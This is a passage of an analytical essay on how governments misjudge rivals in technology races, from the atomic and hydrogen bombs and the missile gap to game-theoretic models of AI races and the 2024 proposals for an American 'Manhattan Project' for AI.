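The largest study, Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), covers the people who make such judgements. Friedman collected 63,130 probability judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true about 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Of the officials, 96 per cent would have scored better if they had made every judgement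 less certain.

The officials also tended to believe whatever the question suggested. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two answers should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 such pairs, the total averaged 110 per cent and exceeded 100 per cent in 244 of them.

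Friedman suggests that this habit may contribute to threat inflation. It could also help to hide a threat, depending on the question. An analyst asked in 1942 whether Germany could be close to a bomb would lean towards yes. But an analyst asked in 1948 whether the Soviet Union was still years away from a bomb might also lean towards yes, and so underestimate the threat.

These were quick survey answers, mostly on matters of fact, and formal intelligence work can do better. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were too cautious overall. Another study, of 99 American forecasts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. Trained analysts with time to think may not be as overconfident as the surveyed officials, but the ministers and generals who read their work may well be.

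### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, officials in Washington argued over whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to start fusion between light atoms and has almost no limit on its power. The hydrogen bomb is the hardest case for Belfield's argument because this time the rival was working on the weapon too.

At the end of October 1949 the General Advisory Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Oppenheimer, considered a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Nobody yet had a workable design, but the committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. All eight members present advised against the programme. Six said that the United States should never build such a weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to ask other countries to join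 in giving it up, and called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

In response to the fear of a Soviet lead, the majority doubted that an American programme would deter a Soviet one. They said that if the Soviet Union did use a hydrogen bomb, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return.

On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work would continue on all kinds of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. According to Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one and decided within minutes of hearing that they could. His question was about Soviet capability, much like the one American physicists had asked about Germany.

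A week before the announcement, Klaus Fuchs had confessed in Britain to passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs had worked at Los Alamos and knew its early ideas for a hydrogen bomb. The news became public in early February, probably too late to influence the January decision, but it made the next decision more urgent. Later that month, General Herbert Loper, who advised the defence department on atomic weapons, argued that the Soviet Union might already be producing hydrogen bombs. On 10 March Truman secretly approved a plan to give the weapon the highest urgency and prepare for production.

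Truman's advisers were right that there was a rival programme, since Soviet physicists had been studying the problem since the mid-1940s, but Loper's worst case was wrong by years. The United States tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952. It had a force of about 10 million tons of TNT but was far too big to drop from an aircraft. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion and had a force of about 400,000 tons, but it did not test one of the more powerful American type until November 1955. The design Fuchs had known about turned out not to work.

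Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States would have lost little by waiting to develop the hydrogen bomb. York thought that if it had begun a crash programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953, it would have had a powerful hydrogen bomb by late 1955 or early 1956, about when the Soviet Union did. In the meantime it would have had many more atomic bombs than its rival, and by November 1952 it had tested a fusion-free bomb with the force of about 500,000 tons of TNT. Waiting would also have left time to seek an agreement.

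One reply to York is that he wrote with hindsight, since nobody in 1950 knew how fast the two programmes would go. He also assumes that Americans could have found the crucial design idea when they needed it. Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found it in early 1951, while working on the programme that York would have postponed. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, dismissed the hope of an agreement in his memoirs, writing that Stalin and his officials would have taken American restraint for a trick, or for weakness they could exploit.

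Sakharov's point counts against the hope that the Soviet Union would have matched American restraint, but it does not weaken York's main argument. York assumed that the Soviet Union would go ahead anyway, and asked how much harm a short Soviet lead could have done to a country that already had hundreds of atomic bombs. The opponents of the crash programme were closer to the truth about that than Loper was, though they could not have been sure of it in 1950.

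### Why the estimates go wrong

Secrecy makes errors larger, but they can go in either direction. It hid both how few missiles the Soviet Union had in 1960 and how close it was to an atomic bomb in 1948. Deception pushes estimates in a particular direction, which changes with circumstances. *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (Mihalka, 1982) found that the weaker the Soviet Union was, the more it claimed superiority. If a rival behaves this way, loud claims should worry an intelligence agency less than silence, but Washington did not react to Khrushchev that way.

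Analysts who lack evidence about a rival tend to reason from what they know about their own side, as American physicists did with Germany in 1942. Soviet leaders in the 1970s were cheating and assumed that the Americans would too. The same habit can make a rival look less dangerous, as when American officials were satisfied with rough equality in missiles and expected Moscow to be too.

Some agencies also gain from alarm, as the Air Force did from the missile gap. Latham describes another incentive, which can favour alarm or reassurance depending on what the president already believes. Presidents can't check most of what their intelligence directors tell them, so they judge the directors partly by whether their reports seem plausible. A president who is 80 per cent sure that the Soviet threat is high would expect a director who is always right to report a high threat 80 per cent of the time,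 and a director who is right 70 per cent of the time to report one only 62 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). An alarming report therefore makes a director look more competent to this president and a reassuring one makes the director look less competent, so a less able director who wants to keep the job has a reason to hold back good news.

Latham tested the idea by measuring how hawkish each president was, partly from defence speeches made before the president had access to secret reports. More hawkish presidents received higher estimates of Soviet forces, and the link was stronger for long-range forecasts, which are harder to check. Because the reports were top secret, the higher estimates can't have been meant to frighten voters. But the 300 estimates cover fewer than ten presidents, so they can't be counted as separate tests. The missile gap also fits the theory poorly, since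 the estimates were most alarming under Eisenhower, who didn't believe them.

The pressure to please can produce underestimates too. During the Vietnam War, the Johnson administration wanted to hear that it was wearing the enemy down. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, found that the official count of guerrillas in one province was a tenth of the number in captured documents. Senior officials put his memorandum in a folder marked "indefinite hold".

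Fear of being blamed for mistakes mostly pushes estimates upwards. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA study of the agency's own Soviet analysis, reports that analysts leaned towards the worst case for much the same reason as McNamara's planners: they saw an overestimate as no worse than buying too much insurance. They rarely considered that Soviet forces might partly be a response to American ones.

Bollfrass found many estimates that were too low, even though blame may push estimates up. That pressure may be strongest for judgements about a feared enemy, which everyone in the government is watching, and much weaker for a country such as Pakistan, whose progress American intelligence underestimated. Agencies may also overcorrect for their last embarrassment. The forecasts that were too low in the 1960s came after the missile gap. After Wohlstetter criticised those forecasts, the CIA let a group of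 outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates in 1976, and the group saw Soviet plans as more threatening than the CIA's own analysts did.

### Wrong in hindsight and wrong at the time

One reader objected that Belfield's essay judged the atomic scientists with hindsight. The reader argued that a government facing uncertainty has to weigh the possible outcomes, which in 1942 included a Nazi monopoly on the bomb.

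Suppose a sprint costs C and averts a loss of L if the rival is racing. If p is the probability that the rival is racing, the sprint is worth it on average when pL > C. With a loss of 100 and a cost of 5, the threshold is 5 per cent, so even a fairly unlikely race justifies a sprint. If the sprint also adds an expected loss of 30, whether or not the rival is racing, the threshold rises to 35 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody could measure the real ones precisely.

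A sprint is wrong in hindsight if the rival turns out not to have been racing, but it was wrong at the time only if the evidence that the government had, or could easily have got, made a race too unlikely to justify sprinting. The American decision of 1942 was wrong in hindsight but probably not at the time, because a German bomb seemed possible and the loss would have been enormous. By the end of 1944, after the papers from Strasbourg, the probability that Germany was racing was close to zero, and the German threat could no longer justify the pace.

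Whether fear of a missile gap justified a US response depends on the response. Spreading bombers over more airfields was cheap and added little danger, so in 1958 even a small chance of a large Soviet force was reason enough to do it, while building a thousand new missiles required a much better reason. It also depends on who was judging, because the government had lower forecasts that RAND's analysts never saw.

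In the hydrogen bomb dispute, the two sides disagreed mainly about L, the loss the United States would suffer from a Soviet lead. A Soviet programme was likely, and the advisory committee's argument did not depend on its being unlikely. If a Soviet lead would have meant a loss of only 20 on the same scale, a sprint with losses totalling 35 would have been a mistake even if the Soviets were certain to be racing. Advocates who thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic would have sprinted even if the chance of a Soviet programme were small, so better intelligence about Soviet laboratories could not have settled the disagreement.

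The analysts' idea of over-insurance counts the 5 but leaves out the 30 for added danger. That puts the threshold for a sprint at 5 per cent, when under the rule it should be 35. An official's private threshold may be lower still. Someone who would suffer twice the loss for missing a threat, and would never have to answer for the added danger, would want to sprint at 2.5 per cent.

Overconfidence does most harm when the threshold for sprinting is high. If an adviser as overconfident as Friedman's officials is 90 per cent sure that a rival is racing, the real chance is nearer 57 per cent. A government with a threshold of 35 per cent should still sprint. But if sprinting added a danger of 55 instead of 30, the threshold would be 60 per cent, and a government that took the adviser's estimate at face value would sprint when it should hold back.

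## Does knowing more about a rival make a race safer?

Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) quote the remark to show how much uncertainty about Germany mattered. Better information should slow a race if false beliefs are causing needless haste. But two rivals can also learn from it that they are nearly level, which is when they gain most from cutting corners.

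In a race, each side chooses how careful to be partly by guessing what the other will do. The rule for deciding whether to sprint leaves this out, because it treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Several mathematical models cover what happens when each side's guesses improve, and their results differ.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

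A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret an enmity of 0.4 to mean that a rival's victory seems 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

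Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a lead of Δ, and it wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race. To overtake it, the rival must make up the lead by dropping precautions, so the rival's own safety has to fall just below s − Δ. If the rival does this, it wins and can expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the rival can expect (1 − e)s. The rival has no reason to prefer either course when

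s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, e, because any more caution would tempt the rival to overtake. Once the lead is as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety.

When enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. The rival could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but winning that way would be worth no more to it than staying behind, which is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

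### What a false alarm costs

Suppose the leader is still 0.3 ahead but believes its lead is only 0.1. The formula then gives a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider such mistakes, because both teams know the true gap in this version of their model. The example therefore applies their formula outside the model, but it does illustrate how misjudging a rival's progress can increase the danger. The leader gains nothing from the added risk, because a rival 0.3 behind could not have won even by taking no precautions.

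If the leader instead overestimates its lead, believing it to be 0.5, it takes every precaution, and a rival that knows the true gap can win with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster is then about 30 per cent, lower than if the leader had judged its lead correctly. A government that mainly fears losing will prefer to overestimate its rival, as McNamara's planners did, although in this example that error is much more dangerous.

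Lowering the enmity makes a race safer, as widening the lead does. Bova and colleagues studied a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits, which would make losing less painful. Suppose every company pledged half the prize and considered the money going to the chosen causes 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity in the example would fall from 0.5 to about 0.31, and a lead of 0.3 would then allow a safety level of 0.96. States would find such a pledge harder to trust, because no court could make the winner pay.

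### Why ignorance can be safer

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In the second, private information, each team knows only its own. In the third, public information, every team knows everyone's. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to the first condition, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

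The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting safety. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | µ = 1 | µ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 8% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 16% |

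Complete ignorance is the safest condition in both columns, though it can still be dangerous. With an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in the other two conditions. Ignorance helps because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose anyway and has little reason not to gamble, whereas a team that has no idea whether it is weak has an even chance of winning and facing the risks of its own unsafe system.

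Governments can hardly avoid knowing their own capabilities, so the comparison between private and public information matters more. Which is safer depends on µ and on the enmity between the teams. Under private information, a winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if its rival is weaker still. With two teams, the chance of this falls as 1/µ². Under public information, the winner takes large risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are very capable, and the chance of a close race falls only as 1/µ. Public information can therefore be safer when µ is small, because weak teams are then common, while private information is safer when µ is large.

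The risk also depends on the number of teams. With public information, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, five teams have a 67 per cent chance of disaster and two teams have 42 per cent. But if the enmity between those two is 1, the chance rises back to 67 per cent. In this model, a country that merged its companies but still faced one hated foreign rival could lose all the safety it had gained from having fewer competitors.

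### Races that luck can decide

The team with the higher score always wins in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Real research involves luck, and the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues allows for it. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and each has a performance level, k, which is again its capability minus its safety. The first state's chance of winning is

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)],

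where exp is the exponential function and m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. If m is 1, a performance lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 52.5 per cent chance, barely better than a coin toss. If m is 6 the chance is 65 per cent, and if m is 20 it is 88 per cent. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model turns into the older one.

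When the model includes luck, public information is usually safer than private information. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close cut their safety sharply. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information was safer until decisiveness (m) reached about 6, and private information was safer above that.

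Luck makes the difference because it most reduces the temptation to cut corners when two states can see that they are level, which is when that temptation is strongest. If luck plays no part, both know that the smallest cut in safety will decide who wins. If it plays a large part, the same cut only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so both become much more careful. States that cannot see each other's progress don't know when the race is close, so luck changes their behaviour less.

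Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as researchers learn what will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass of uranium-235 ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much closer to a bomb another year of work would bring them. By 1942 there was much less uncertainty. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, revealing capabilities should make a race safer in its early years but could make it more dangerous near the end, which is probably when governments most want to know how far their rivals have got.

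The model also covers disasters that the loser might cause, for example by running a dangerous test during the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well as the winner's, the risk of disaster was higher under all three information conditions, because each state got less of the benefit of its own caution and so took less care. They also found that a state takes fewer precautions when its rival is less concerned about disasters.

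A lead makes a race safer only if it is large enough. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) simulated two AI developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Giving one developer cheaper computing could at first make a disaster more likely, but as the price fell towards zero, the chance of a safe outcome rose towards 100 per cent, because the other developer could no longer compete and the favoured one could spend freely on safety. Helping a laggard catch up did harm whenever better performance made safety much more expensive, which Jensen and colleagues think is the more likely case.

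### How well the history fits

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap to illustrate the danger of private information. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing what missiles it had.

The missile gap fits their model badly. In the model, a state cannot see how strong its rival is but knows the true odds of facing a strong one, whereas American analysts had the odds wrong. The model may therefore understate how much accurate information would help when one side is badly misinformed. However, the United States built its thousand Minutemen after learning the truth from satellites, so the suggestion that Soviet honesty might have prevented the race looks too hopeful.

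Sputnik better illustrates what can happen when a close rival reveals itself. Before the Soviet launch in October 1957, Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme, whose Vanguard project was running late. The launch changed his mind. An American launch failed that December, and the country's first satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

South Africa's nuclear programme suggests that secrecy can help prevent a race. The country assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, and no race followed. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to South Africa's rivals not knowing how far behind they were. But the country may also have had few rivals able to respond, which weakens the evidence that secrecy helped.

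These cases mainly show whether states hurried. The model predicts how many precautions a state gives up, and states have often hurried without giving up many. The paper's best example of a state giving up precautions is the first atomic test. Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations and tests. The scientists did enough work to show that such a fire was improbable, but Teller and some of his colleagues were still worried when the test went ahead. By then, however, it was July 1945, and nobody in charge still feared a German bomb.

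### Noticing when a rival speeds up

In all these models, each side chooses its level of safety only once. Real rivals can watch each other for years and respond, so each side can also use information to check that the other is still holding back.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* with two companies that can change speed at any time. Their top speed is 1, and safety research advances at a slower, steady rate, g. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at top speed or pace themselves by moving only as fast as safety research.

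Each company can keep the other pacing by threatening to race as soon as it sees the other speed up. The threat is weaker if a company can hide its progress. A company whose work stays hidden for a time L can race for that long before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. If g is one half and the delay is one year, the company gains half a year's worth of work at top speed, and it can keep that lead afterwards. A longer delay makes racing in secret more tempting.

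How much the delay matters depends on the risk of disaster. In the simplest case, this risk stays constant while AI is ahead of safety research. Let α be the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies will not pace themselves, however well they can see each other. If it is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can last whatever the delay, because racing is too dangerous to be worth it even against a rival that races. Between these limits, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

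A government in this middle range would need to know how far its rival had got and how soon it would notice a change in the rival's pace. States have sometimes been slow to notice, taking more than fifteen years in the case of the Soviet biological weapons programme. A threat to respond to cheating does little to deter a state that expects to go unnoticed for that long.

But faster detection doesn't always help. Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied companies that can't restart once they stop. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, it can make sense for each to carry on forever because the other will, and disaster is then certain.

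They then added doubt about whether the other company is the kind that would ever stop. With very little trust, both companies race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each company loses little by waiting to see the other stop before stopping itself. Early stopping becomes possible again only when detection is faster still. A modest improvement in what two wary rivals can see of each other might therefore leave both waiting for the other to stop first.

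Both papers are about companies, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest only briefly that the results might apply to competition between the United States and China. For the results to apply, both governments would have to believe that a disaster would ruin them too, and that it was likely enough to justify slowing down. If either government thought the danger was slight, perfect intelligence about its rival would not stop it from racing.

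### An experiment in which players could see everything

Fernández Domingos and Han ran one of the few direct tests of how people behave in an AI race, an experiment in which 338 people played such a race in pairs. Before each choice, players could see their opponent's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk, which put them close to the public-information condition.

The winner received 100 units of play money, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. If both players always chose the safe option, each could expect about 59 units. If both always chose the unsafe option, each could expect about 61 units under the 10 per cent cap, 27 under the 60 per cent cap and 7 under the 90 per cent cap.

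From the second round on, players still chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time under the 10 per cent cap and about 56 per cent of the time under each of the others. These results did not support the prediction that the highest cap would make people more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after seeing how people played, so that group's higher figure was not part of the original test.

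In the unplanned analyses, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply among players whose own last move had been safe. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout, which would make the two players' choices correlate even if neither was reacting to the other. The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance adjusts for this, and in it the effect of the opponent's last move was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

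Players whose first move was unsafe tended to choose unsafely later as well. They made that move before they had fallen behind or seen the opponent do anything, so some of what looks like a response to a rival may have been the players' own inclination.

Because every player could see everything, the experiment cannot show whether seeing a rival makes people more or less careful. It also cannot show that rivalry caused the risk-taking, since nobody played without a rival. Answering both questions would require two new groups, one playing against a hidden opponent and one playing alone.

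A game between strangers is a poor guide to how states behave for other reasons too. The players were anonymous, played for stakes of a few pounds, and could not talk or make agreements. A setback hurt only the winner, so a cautious player could stay safe by losing, whereas in the models a disaster ruins everyone. Each player also decided alone, within two minutes. Governments decide over months or years, on the advice of ministries, laboratories and armed services that may gain or lose from the decision. They can also spy on a rival, negotiate with it or mislead it about their own progress.

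## Who proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024, and on what evidence about China?

Between June and November 2024, a former OpenAI researcher, some allies of Donald Trump and a congressional commission each proposed an American "Manhattan Project" for AI. They meant different things by it, and only the researcher described a single government-backed national project that would absorb the competing companies. As far as the public record goes, none of them showed that China had a project to build AGI.

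### Aschenbrenner's merged laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on how to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work. In his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published on 4 June 2024, he expected AGI by about 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that this forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

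In a chapter called *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading AI companies would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), perhaps through a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. He compared the arrangement to the defence department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. One trillion dollars is about 3 per cent of annual US output, more than seven times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

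Aschenbrenner said he was predicting a government AI project, not recommending one, but he also called it the only sane option. He thought private companies could not keep their secrets from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command what might become the most powerful weapon in the world. He also worried that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous stage of development, whereas a merged project with a healthy lead could slow down.

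He did not think China was ahead. American companies had committed much more to AI than any Chinese effort had, he wrote, and within a few years their better algorithms might help them as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he saw two ways for China to catch up. It could steal the algorithms, because security at the American companies was so poor and the key ideas so simple that someone could pass them on in a one-hour call. It could also build faster than the United States. In the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he expected the largest future clusters to need about 100 gigawatts.

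These arguments are about what China could do, and Aschenbrenner offered much less evidence of what its government was trying to do. He wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised, and thought Americans should "operate under the assumption that we will face a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He reasoned that the advances that would alert Washington would alert Beijing too. American physicists had reasoned in much the same way about Germany in 1942, though Aschenbrenner had better evidence of the rival's capability, since Chinese companies were already training large AI models.

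Aschenbrenner also used the history of the atomic bomb to show how late governments react. He recounted Szilard's warnings and the British report that an American committee ignored for months. He left out that Germany had no bomb programme for the Americans to beat.

He imagined a scenario in which the merged project's safety measurements look ambiguous and officials wonder whether to delay the next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen their AI and is racing ahead. He didn't say what the officials should do, only that a government would take such a choice more seriously than a start-up would. So even the best-known advocate of a single national project expected fear of China to affect its safety decisions.

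### The draft order of July 2024

The only public source for the second proposal is The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024). While Trump was running for president, his allies were drafting an executive order on AI. Under a heading about making America "first in AI", they planned a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology. They also wanted an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and "industry-led" agencies that would evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries.

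An anonymous source told the newspaper that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank led by Trump's former chief economic adviser Larry Kudlow and other former Trump officials, had worked on the draft. The institute replied that the draft was not its official position. The campaign pointed to an earlier statement that only Trump and authorised staff could announce policy.

The Washington Post's article mentions no claim in the draft about how far China had got. Trump had recently said on a podcast that Silicon Valley "geniuses" had told him AI needed more energy if the United States was to compete with China. The newspaper also said that more military spending on AI would probably benefit contractors such as Anduril, Palantir and Scale, whose executives had close ties to the Republican Party.

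In this draft, "Manhattan Project" seems to have meant little more than a large military programme. Several such programmes, run with industry and under fewer rules, would have left the companies competing with one another.

### The Commission's first recommendation

The third proposal, which carried more official weight, came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security. The proposal was the first of ten key recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners voted to approve.

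The commissioners presented their recommendation and evidence in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). They asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, the executive branch could sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system for speeding up urgent defence orders.

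The programme would be a sprint, but the commissioners did not ask AI companies to merge. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to work through contracts with those companies. He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry.

The recommendation included no safety conditions. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken answered that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. He acknowledged risks along the way and said the country would have to confront them.

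Most of the Commission's evidence pointed to an American lead. The commissioners wrote that most experts put the United States ahead in generative AI. They cited engineers who thought in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind, and the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, who said in April that the gap was at least two years. The commissioners also put the United States ahead in advanced chips and total computing power. But by June 2024, some analysts thought the best models from the Chinese companies Baidu and Zhipu had roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on some measures. China was also investing heavily and aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

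None of this was evidence that China was trying to build AGI, and some of the chapter's evidence suggests it wasn't. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024, and the next month the head of Baidu complained that the country had too many, which wasted computing power. A government racing to build AGI would more likely have concentrated its scarce chips in a few places. Chinese regulators were also requiring companies to test their models with at least 20,000 questions. Companies had to submit a list of 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the models would refuse to answer, about half of them political. These rules suggest the government cared about controlling AI at least as much as developing it quickly.

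The commissioners also described China's military interest in AI, citing a study of almost 2,000 contracts that its armed forces awarded in 2020. Of these, 119 appeared to concern AI directly, most often for autonomous vehicles. The commissioners warned that the sample was dated. The contracts show that the Chinese military wanted AI, but drones and image analysis are far from AGI.

Fear of a rival seems to have influenced China's AI policy too. In May 2017, Google's AlphaGo program beat China's top player of the board game Go. Chinese commentators called the loss a "Sputnik moment", and two months later the government published its plan to lead in AI by 2030.

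### Was the evidence too thin?

The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the recommendation on the day the Commission published it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", and Lovely searched the Commission's report for evidence. AGI appeared only a handful of times in its 793 pages, always in the call for an American race. Lovely also checked China's 2017 plan, which set a target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. That was not far above ordinary market forecasts, and modest for a country that expected to transform the world economy.

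Lovely also listed technical mistakes, such as a sentence that treats OpenAI, a company, as an AI model. These reflect badly on the drafting but have no bearing on what China was doing. The inconsistent definition of AGI matters more. In a single sentence, the commissioners defined it both as AI "as good as or better than" people across all kinds of thinking and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is far higher, so Congress would have been funding a race to AGI without an agreed standard for when it had been reached.

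One reader objected that a public plan from 2017 is almost no evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted by late 2024. Lovely agreed that it was not the best guide, but thought it significant that a commission devoted to China had found nothing better. The commissioners may have had evidence they didn't publish, since they received classified briefings and could put what they learned in a secret annex.

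Lovely compared the episode to the missile gap. The comparison only partly fits, because the alarming estimates of the late 1950s had the Soviet Union pulling ahead, while the commissioners said the United States led. They were closer to Kennedy's officials in late 1961, who knew the United States was ahead and kept building missiles because the Soviet Union might catch up.

### The case for not waiting

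Kuiken responded to the demand for proof by arguing that it might come too late. He told Axios that he had urged his fellow commissioners to expect China's progress to surprise them at any moment, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them one day that China was further ahead than they had thought. The recommendation was therefore unlikely to be based on secret evidence of a Chinese AGI project, because someone who had such evidence would hardly need to argue for acting without it.

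He also said that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" (Washington Times, 2024). If the loss would be that large, even a small chance that China is racing to build AGI can justify the United States racing too.

Kuiken's warning has some historical support. Three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, American intelligence agencies were still forecasting when it would have one. In January 2025, two months after the Commission reported, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised many Americans, much as Kuiken had warned. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair by then, called the timing "really quite helpful" because the new administration was considering tighter export controls.

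Almost no news about China could count against Kuiken's argument. By his reasoning, the United States should hurry if the agencies report Chinese progress and expect a surprise if they report none. He did not say what would change his mind. General Groves also assumed the worst about Germany, but he eventually sent people to check.

His argument also leaves out the danger that a sprint might add. The greater that danger, the more likely a Chinese race would have to be to justify a sprint. Washington could also prepare for a surprise more cheaply, and without hurrying the development of AGI, by spying harder on Chinese AI or protecting American companies' secrets.

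Later advocates cited the 2024 proposals in support of their own. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and protect such an effort, cites both the Commission and Aschenbrenner as signs of growing demand for government involvement. It also says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. If so, that is a strong reason to improve the companies' security. But growing calls for an American project are not evidence that China has one.

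### Would China sit and watch?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raised a different objection, arguing that China would notice an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence and act to counter it. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argued that Chinese leaders would have reason to fear that the United States might use a superintelligence to dominate them or might lose control of it. China could start its own project or sabotage the American one, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. The three call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

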